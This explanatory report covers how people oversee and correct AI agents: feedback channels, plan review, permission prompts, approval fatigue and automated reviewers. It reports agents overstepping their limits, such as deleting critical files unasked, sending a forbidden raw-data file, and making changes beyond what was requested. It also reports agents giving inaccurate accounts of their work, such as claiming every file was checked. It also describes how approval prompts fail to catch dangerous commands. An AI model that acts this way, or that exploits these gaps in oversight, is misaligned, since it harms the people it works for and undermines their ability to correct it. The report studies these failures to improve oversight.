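# Conversational human feedback for overseeing and correcting AI agents

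## What is a conversational feedback channel, and what can it carry?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web, over many steps and towards a goal that a person has set. The idea is decades old, but *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) explains that agents now run on large language models, a recent change that lets them take requests in ordinary language and use a wide range of tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the model and its harness together as the agent. The harness is the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

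A person who gives such a system a long task usually stays in touch with it while it works. A feedback channel is any agreed way for them to exchange plans, questions, approvals, corrections and reports about the work. Examples include a chat window, an Approve button, a star rating, and a file of standing instructions that the agent reads each morning.

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to delete every file older than seven years from a folder of 400 client files. Partway through, the manager remembers that a few of those clients are still contesting their bills, and types "keep the ones under dispute". The agent carries on to the end and reports that it checked every file. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent that manages storage on a server deletes old files, including critical project documents, without asking the owner, who had meant to look through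 the files first.

When the job ends, the manager sees the final report, the message in which the agent says what it did and found. The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of the agent's steps, including tool calls, outputs, reasoning text, and screenshots. The folder itself, as the agent left it, is what Anthropic calls the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the office, "I checked every file" is a sentence in the final report. The trace would show whether the agent read all 400 files, but the folder would not, because the agent could have kept or deleted a file without opening it.

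### What passes each way

The person sends instructions, approvals, corrections and ratings. The agent sends plans, questions, its trace or a summary of it, and a final report. Bansal and colleagues sort the content by what each side needs to know. The agent needs to know the person's goal, their preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. The person needs to know what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it reached the goal. The two lists depend on each other. The manager could save the disputed files only after learning in time, from something on the screen or a lucky memory, that they would be lost.

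*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that gives an agent's messages to people a fixed form. It has four message types, each with a rule for what the agent does while it waits and what kind of answer it can take. The last column applies these types to the office job.

| Message | What the agent does meanwhile | Reply it expects | In the file-deletion job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Stops at once | Allow or deny | "May I delete this batch?" |
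| Clarification | Pauses that line of work | One of the options on offer | "Does age run from the opening of the file or from its last change?" |
| Solicitation | Waits for the missing item | Text, a file or other data | "Please send the list of open disputes." |
| Notification | Carries on | None, or an acknowledgement | "I checked every file." |

A2H is a proposal that its designers tried out in one simulated software-maintenance scenario, so it doesn't show how well such messages work. It does show how much the form of a message limits the answer. A manager who can choose only Allow or Deny cannot reply "yes, except the ones under dispute". Liang and colleagues allow for such answers with an optional Modify button and a comment field in the reply, but their sample reply is a click on Approve with the comment field empty. The protocol also treats reports of finished work as notifications,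 which require no answer, although these are the messages the manager has most reason to question.

Refusals and admissions of inability fit less neatly. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which catalogues agents' actions, lists them beside questions and reports, and a person overseeing deletions would want to receive them. But users can miss important messages if an agent sends everything. In another of the cases that Bansal and colleagues sketch, a social-media agent informs its user of every draft and schedule change, and the user misses the one notice that mattered, that the agent had moved a post to coincide with a sensitive event.

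*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's prompts from their feedback by timing. A prompt tries to prevent errors before the system acts, while feedback evaluates what the system has already done. This distinction works well for a chatbot, which answers and then waits, but a message sent to an agent in the middle of a long task can be both. If an agent is deleting files and the person writes "Keep the ones under dispute," the message is feedback on the deletions already made, though it may come too late for those files, and a new instruction for the files that remain.

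Feedback can also be explicit, such as a rating or correction, or implicit. A system infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as clicks, skips or time spent on a page. If the manager restores three files from the recycle bin without comment, that is also feedback, provided the agent or its developer can see it.

### A score, a choice and a sentence

Suppose the manager has only a thumbs-down button and presses it halfway through the job. The agent learns that something is wrong, but not what. The problem might be the cutoff date, the folder, or that the agent is deleting when it should archive, or the manager may just have wanted it to ask first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the information in a pass-or-fail reward at a single bit per attempt. A five-star rating carries at most about 2.3 bits and still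 doesn't identify the cause.

A choice between two answers also yields one bit, but it can answer a more specific question. If the agent shows two plans, one that deletes everything older than seven years and one that makes an exception for clients with open disputes, the manager can settle the question with a click. But the agent can offer that pair only if it has already thought of disputes. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a bare comparison also leaves out how strongly the person prefers one answer, and why. The advantage of comparisons is that people can supply them easily.

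Language feedback is feedback in ordinary sentences. For example, "Keep the ones under dispute" tells the agent both what it got wrong and how to fix it. The usual argument for language feedback is that a sentence can locate a mistake, name a rule that the agent broke or suggest a repair. A comment can also mix praise and criticism, as in "Fine on the old invoices, but leave the contracts alone." *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that any single number standing in for such a comment is more or less arbitrary.

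*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the difference for a stylised problem. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options at each step. It proposes a whole sequence, receives feedback, and tries again. The paper's measure of difficulty, the "transfer eluder dimension", is roughly the longest run of attempts in which the feedback so far still leaves the value of the next attempt uncertain. A smaller dimension means an easier problem. The last column gives the result for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

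| What the learner receives after each attempt | Difficulty grows at most like | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | a constant | about 1 |

The largest drop is between the first two rows. A learner that knows only pass or fail has to search through whole sequences, while one that knows where it first went wrong can fix that step and move on to the next. The same applies to the office job, where each of 400 files must be either kept or deleted. Pass or fail on the finished folder leaves 2^400 combinations to search, a number with 121 digits. Pointing out the first wrong file each time reduces the search to hundreds of rounds, and it also reveals the right choice for that file, since there is only one other option.

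The manager's sentence does better than any file-by-file correction because it covers every disputed file at once, including ones the manager has forgotten. This works only if the agent can find out which clients are in dispute. If nothing in the folder records it, the agent can't do what the manager wants, even though the sentence makes clear what that is. Xu and colleagues' results depend on comparable conditions: the learner must be able to check whether a possible explanation fits the feedback, the true explanation must be among those it considers, and the feedback may be noisy but not systematically misleading. Real office correspondence will not always meet these conditions.

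Verbal feedback can carry as little information as a numeric reward. Xu and colleagues give the example of a learner that guesses coin tosses and is told only "match" or "miss", which carries the same information as a reward of one or zero. Similarly, "Wrong, try again" tells an agent no more than a thumbs-down. If the reply to the coin guess adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the learner can rule out whole groups of explanations.

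*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in the replies that agents receive during use. Evaluative content indicates how well the last step went, and directive content indicates how it should change. "Thanks, looks good" is only evaluative, while "You should have checked the file first" is both. Almost any reply has some evaluative content (even a user who just asks again is probably dissatisfied), but only some contain a usable correction. Wang and colleagues use both signals because the directive one is richer but scarcer.

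Human studies add some evidence to the proofs. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) compares a robot system that learned from comparative sentences about its movements with one that learned from people's choices between movements. Participants gave the sentence-based system subjective scores that were 23.9% higher on average, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. That time saving is modest, far smaller than the exponential gap in the table, and robot movements are very different from client files.

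The ranking can reverse when feedback comes in bulk. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contrasts comparisons, in which a person chooses between behaviours, with demonstrations, in which a person shows the whole correct behaviour. Demonstrations reveal far more about what the person values when there is little feedback, but comparisons overtake them with unlimited data, because a large enough set of comparisons puts all possible behaviours in order. A company that collects hundreds of thousands of judgements to train a model can therefore do well with clicks, but the manager should use a sentence because they have only one chance to speak before the next file goes.

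A text box does not ensure that people will write good feedback. Sharma and colleagues draw on research into teaching, where feedback helps when it is timely, specific and tied to a goal, and can do harm when it is vague. They conclude that the interface has to help people put their criticism into words, and that a thumbs-down button or an empty text box is not enough by itself.

### How long a correction lasts

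The same sentence of feedback can affect one job or every later job, depending on where it enters. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts methods by this entry point. It defines "verbal reinforcement learning" as any method in which an agent improves through natural-language feedback, whether from a person, a program or the agent itself, and distinguishes three roles for language.

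Language can define the task. The instruction "Delete client files older than seven years" sets the goal and implies what counts as success. Language can also correct the agent during a single episode without changing the model. The manager's remark about disputes does this, and its effect ends with the conversation. Finally, language can serve as training material that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and such a change affects all future interactions. Developers often convert the sentences into scores or preferences before training, which loses much of the wording.

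Tayal and colleagues describe how a coding agent can go through all three within one development cycle. The written description of a bug sets the task, and error messages from failed tests guide the agent's next revision. Later, developers train the model on the successful and failed attempts. The office manager has no such cycle, so next January the agent will open the same folder without the dispute rule unless someone has put it in the new instruction, trained it in, or written it down.

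Saving a correction in writing is an intermediate case. Tayal and colleagues class it as correction of a single episode, but note that memory can extend the effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented example. Each session begins with an empty context window (the text available to the model), and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, two kinds of notes carry knowledge between sessions. People write one kind in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes the other from the corrections and preferences it has encountered. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes. Anthropic advises people to add a line to CLAUDE.md when they find themselves repeating a correction from last time.

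A note of this kind is easy to read, change or delete, unlike a model's weights. But the agent decides what is worth saving and doesn't save something in every session, so the manager can't assume that a passing remark was kept. The model treats the notes as context and may fail to follow them. If two notes conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic therefore recommends specific wording, and for actions that must never happen it points users to a hook, a piece of code that runs before the tool call and can block it whatever the model decides. "Never delete a file with an open dispute" is a good note, but a lock on those files would be safer. Tayal and colleagues also warn that an agent can carry a mistake from one episode into the next through its memory.

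### From the advice taker to plain sentences

People planned to correct machines by talking to them long before any machine could understand them. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The statements would be in a formal language, most likely a form of predicate logic, and the program was still a plan when McCarthy and Minsky described it in a progress report at MIT. Fifty years later, researchers were getting results from a much narrower channel. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) used a framework called TAMER to have people teach a program to play Tetris through positive and negative signals, in about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. Christiano and colleagues turned to learning from human preferences in 2017,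 and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the approach to language models on a large scale. Tayal and colleagues note that a version with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Researchers returned to feedback in sentences at about the same time. In 2022 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues showed that short corrective remarks could fix a robot's mistaken steps without changing the rest of its plan, and in 2023 the Reflexion agents of Shinn and colleagues stored written comments on their own attempts to use in later ones. Coding agents now accept corrections in everyday English, which no one has to translate into logic first.

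## When can a person step in, and who decides when?

The office manager in the deletion job spoke up once, partway through, because they happened to remember something. Most agent products give people more chances to step in. A person can set standing rules before any job, review a plan before work begins, answer permission prompts for single actions, interrupt the agent while it works, answer its questions, and review the result at the end. The table applies these to the office job.

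| Point of contact | Who starts it | What the manager sees | What they can change | What it costs them | What it is too late to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | The manager | Settings and a file of instructions | What the agent may touch in any job | Foreseeing the trouble | Nothing |
| Plan review | The product, before work starts | The steps the agent intends to take | The steps and the method | Reading, and a short wait | Nothing in the folder |
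| Permission prompt | A setting or an automated check | One proposed action | That action | One small interruption each time | Every earlier action |
| Interruption | The manager, at any moment | The agent's steps as they happen | All the work still to come | Watching | Files already gone for good |
| Agent's question | The agent, when it is unsure | A question, perhaps with options | The point in question | Attention, and a delay | Whatever the agent did on earlier guesses |
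| Final review | The manager, after the job | The report, the trace and the folder | Repairs, or a second run | Checking finished work | Every permanent deletion in the job |

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source research prototype of the same name, which has a version of all six. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns the steps of a job to other agents, which browse the web, write code and handle files. The user counts as a member of this team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user too.

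### Before the work starts

Standing rules take no effort during the job, but the person has to imagine the mistake first. A Magentic-UI user can list the websites that the browsing agent may visit, and the agent then needs explicit approval for any other site. Coding agents take similar rules from settings and instruction files. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised the instruction file and called it "the most important asset". Others used the default mode and didn't change the settings. People based their rules on failures they had already met or could imagine, so the office manager would probably have written a rule about disputes only after losing a disputed file.

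Plan review happens when the person knows the task but the agent hasn't yet acted. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator asks about the request if it is unclear. Otherwise it writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator write a new plan, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a Python program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

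Their example is a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear enough and a plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct that step in a few seconds. When 12 people tried the system, they often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Some were disappointed when the agent ignored their edits.

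A plan states what an agent intends to do, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used it as a proxy for what the agent did, and judged the output partly by how good the plan looked. One developer read the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." In the office, a plan with the step "check each file for an open dispute" would reassure the manager, but the agent could still skip the check.

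### While the agent works

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Magentic-UI asks more selectively. Its developers labelled each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent scrolls a page without asking, because scrolling is never irreversible, but it always asks before uploading a file. Clicking a button may be irreversible, depending on the button, so a separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve the click. The developers' labels and that model's judgments therefore determine which actions the user is asked about.

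The prompt lets the user either approve or refuse. Four of the 12 participants also wanted to be able to change the plan at that point. Half of them thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want prompts before payments.

Each prompt takes only a moment, but a long job can produce many. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they did this. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve this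 way than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often they had used agents. Approving a familiar, harmless command quickly is reasonable, so these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

A person can interrupt an agent to deal with a problem nobody predicted. A Magentic-UI user sees the agent's steps appear beside a live view of its browser. They can pause the agent, type a correction, or take over the browser to do part of the job by hand before letting the agent continue. Some participants stepped in when the agent was slow or had made a mistake, such as choosing Monday's prices for a weekend visit. Others took over out of curiosity or because they preferred to enter sensitive information themselves.

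To interrupt at the right moment, a person has to watch the agent all the time. One participant said that doing so "defeats the whole purpose". The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews rarely watched their agents and noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Corrections made during a run did not reliably work either. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track after new directions, so the practical remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Four Magentic-UI participants asked for a way to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the job from there. That would help with a bad search, but not with an action that rerunning can't undo, such as a pizza order the agent has already placed.

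Finally, the agent can start the conversation. Magentic-UI's developers gave the Orchestrator a short description of the user and instructed it to try the other agents first, then turn to the user for clarification or when stuck. They chose the wording by testing the system because they had no data showing when to interrupt someone.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the design with simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require browsing, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% when a language model simulated a user who had a human-written plan for each task. Magentic-UI asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, so its questions can't explain all of the improvement. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and in 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer itself.

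Several of the real participants wanted agents to ask more questions when a task was vague, so the low number of questions doesn't necessarily mean that agents should keep quiet. One participant, looking for restaurant recommendations, would have liked the agent to ask about the budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once, so that the agent would interrupt them only once.

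### When the work is done

Magentic-UI ends a job with an answer and any files it has made. The user can check them by opening the record of each step, with its screenshots, or by asking follow-up questions. A follow-up that requires new actions starts another round of planning. One participant in a study of the system went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at results as they appeared. A third noticed that the agent had taken an aquarium's ticket prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study was too small to establish which displays help people find errors.

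Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Their interviewees talked most about the last. Developers complained that they had to review the code again after every fix, since the agent might have changed something else. They often relied on passing tests instead of reading every line, though one pointed out that this check was only as reliable as the tests themselves.

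Once the agent has finished, the person can see everything it did but has the fewest remedies left. A programmer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, but the office manager can inspect the entire folder and still be unable to recover a file the agent permanently deleted.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

The agent has to choose when to ask, because asking about all 400 files would save the manager no time and never asking would mean deleting the disputed ones. Researchers on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step, have long treated this choice as a calculation. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an example called LookOut, a program that scanned the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or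 go ahead and draft the appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't, and the program picked the option with the highest expected value.

For example, suppose a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and a question is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants an appointment. If q is the probability that they do, going ahead is worth q on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − q. LookOut should then do nothing when q is below 0.2, go ahead when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth only 0.6, and LookOut should ask only when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the value of a question falls to 0.5, this range disappears.

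For an agent that is about to act, a rough rule captures the same idea, though it is simpler than Horvitz's own equations. The agent should ask when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the agent is wrong, L is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the person's answer prevents that loss, and c is the burden of asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the office agent has misunderstood which files to delete, the mistake would take 120 minutes to fix, and answering a question takes the manager 5 minutes. If the answer is certain to prevent the mistake (d = 1), asking saves 0.1 × 120 × 1 = 12 minutes on average, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If the answer would prevent the mistake only 30% of the time, asking saves 3.6 minutes on average and the agent should proceed without asking. The time saved equals the time spent when d is about 0.42.

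Asking a person doesn't always solve the problem, because d is low when they don't know the answer, when the question leaves out what they would need to notice, or when they click Approve without reading. If the mistake goes through, it takes just as long to repair, and the person has also spent time on the prompt. When repairs would take 40 hours, asking is still worthwhile under the rule even at d = 0.3, because the expected saving is 0.1 × 2,400 × 0.3 = 72 minutes. This is a reason to reserve prompts for irreversible actions, as Magentic-UI tries to do. A backup of the folder may be better still, since it reduces L whether or not anyone reads the prompt.

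*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reasoning to language models. Its agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and estimates how much an answer would raise the expected value of its best action. That increase is the question's value of information. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once no question is worth more than its penalty. In a test that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10, this method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best version of a simpler method that asks whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. Across all the tasks, which included choosing flights and shopping online, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20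 conditions. However, the agent could ask only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and the researchers set the penalty for asking, which nobody supplies in an office.

Other recent work refines the remaining terms:

- **The loss.** *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. If the manager would spot a misnamed folder at once and rename it, the loss is only those few seconds.
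- **The cost.** *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the effort of reading a question, and adds a surcharge when the answer is unlikely to be useful. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with another task, and an agent that does ask can continue with other work while it waits.
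- **The timing.** Theories of when to ask predict that the value of an answer depends on when it arrives, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out. An answer about a disputed file is useless once the file is gone.

The hardest term is p, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that has misread an instruction without realizing it will set p close to zero and carry on, as the rule allows. Better arithmetic can't fix this, so someone other than the agent must also be able to start the conversation. This is why plan reviews, prompts and interruptions remain useful even when an agent is good at asking.

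### Who stops whom in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

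Anthropic suggests this reflects a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

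| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
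| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent most often stopped to ask about a choice it knew it had to make, while people most often interrupted it because it lacked a fact or had something wrong. People might therefore still need to interrupt the agent even if it asked more questions.

The study covers only one provider's models, and the results on interruptions come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Claude assigned the reasons and the complexity ratings, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the conversations by hand. Claude Code's default settings also push new users towards approving each action individually, so part of the shift may reflect people changing a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, and they may have differed from other users from the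 start.

In the Claude Code sessions of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, users stopped the agent more often than it stopped itself to ask a question, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The full dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents in public. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, a rate Baumann and colleagues call surprisingly low. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. The two datasets cover different developers and tasks, and may also define stops differently. SWE-chat's example of an agent stop is a call to a dedicated question tool, and a count of such calls would miss questions the agent types at the end of a message.

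Interruptions were also a small part of the criticism in SWE-chat. Users pushed back after the agent had finished in about 46% of turns, and pushback and interruptions together affected about half of all turns. Pushback included corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. It also included changed requirements, such as "actually, let's do X instead", where the agent may have done nothing wrong. A language model applied the labels, and in a check against 100 human judgements it correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. The dataset also misses sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced, because those logs never reached the public repository.

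Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had requested (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it shouldn't touch. Most developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

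These preferences partly followed developers' experience. Among developers who had intervened over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of those who had not. The gap was wider for excessive time or spending, at 63% compared with 20%. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands.

In this survey, how much autonomy an agent got depended more on who was using it than on what it was doing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. Under the rule above, when an agent must ask would depend on the stakes of the task, but personal habit seems to have mattered more here. The autonomy levels were self-reported, and nearly two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States.

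### Are people watching, or finding errors late?

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", and other data give this some support. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In SWE-chat, the step that ends planning made up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users often stopped the agent at about the earliest point they could object, just after it had finished its plan and before it changed any code.

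Other evidence suggests that people discover problems later. They pushed back after an agent finished a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted it during one. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work. But they mostly gave them small tasks that finished quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company, so people with longer-running agents may behave differently.

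Auto-approval could also raise the interruption rate even if users are no more watchful. Without prompts, a user has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command they would previously have refused. The same objection then counts as an interruption, and it may come after the command has started. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes, since people also stop an agent because it is slow or they already have what they need.

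A falling rate would be just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there were fewer problems. In SWE-chat, the rates of interruption and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, but those rates are measured by date, not by each user's experience, so they don't test the pattern Anthropic reported.

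The rise shows that experienced users keep stepping in after they stop approving each action, but not that they catch mistakes sooner or catch more of them. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the time between an agent's first wrong step and when someone stops it, and count the errors nobody stopped. In Anthropic's figures, the manager's message about disputed files would count as one interruption whether it arrived before the first deletion or after the three hundredth.

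## Does approving each action catch the dangerous ones?

A permission prompt is easier to test than an interruption, because a researcher can have the prompt ask for approval of a dangerous action and count how many people refuse.

The agent's model proposes an action, often a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and the harness checks it against the standing rules. If no rule settles whether the action may run, the harness pauses the job and displays the command. The person can refuse it, allow it once or, in many products, allow everything similar from then on. If the person refuses, the harness tells the model and the job continues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to then look for another way to reach the goal. If the office manager refuses a command that deletes a batch of files, the agent may come back with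 a different deletion command.

### How approval fatigue sets in

The practitioners in that study said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. This approval fatigue is understandable, because reading a command takes effort and nearly always ends in approval, while approving it immediately lets the job continue. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same pattern at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, and conclude that asking too often "creates its own safety problem".

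Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to keep developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found no reliable difference in how many often did this between developers who carefully reviewed agents' code and those who didn't. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing it more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

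Many people turn off most or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, then, actions would often run with no check at all.

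Even an attentive person can approve a dangerous action, because the prompt may not contain what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports the user had auto-approved actions, and in 31 reports the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

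Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that a user has told to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so even a person who reads the prompt closely has no reason to refuse. In their study, 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while groups that saw more of the details or history approved between 24% and 43%. Twelve requests are too few to cause much fatigue, so missing information probably accounts for a good part of the 55%.

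### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which people should approve, so the high rate is not alarming in itself.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands, and a person refuses 30 prompts. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all five dangerous commands or none of them, so it doesn't show whether the person catches dangerous commands. Someone who refused only the five dangerous commands would have an approval rate of 99.5% and, judged by that rate, would look more careless despite making no mistakes.

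Anthropic contrasts the 97% with plans, 39% of which users reject. People clearly do push back when they have something to object to. But a plan contains choices of method and scope, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A single command offers less to disagree with, particularly if it carries out a plan the user has already accepted. The gap is therefore consistent with users not paying attention to prompts, but it doesn't prove that. Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires knowing in advance which ones are dangerous.

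### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

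Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, since about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

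In the ask-or-proceed rule, these percentages are estimates of d, the chance that a person's answer prevents the loss. The office example had a 10% chance of a mistake that takes 120 minutes to fix. With d at 0.136, asking saves 0.1 × 120 × 0.136 = 1.6 minutes on average, well below the five minutes the manager needs for a considered answer. A prompt that takes two seconds to click would still be worth showing, but only if two seconds of attention catches as much.

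Anthropic's counts also show how far the testers and the reviewer missed the same commands.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than the reviewer alone (89.0%).

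If the testers and the model reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed, matching their 13.6% refusal rate for all the commands. They refused only six, so the commands the model missed were also harder than average for people, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. But even refusing 16 would have raised the total only to 90.5%. A person who misses this many commands adds little as a second check, even if their mistakes are independent of the model's.

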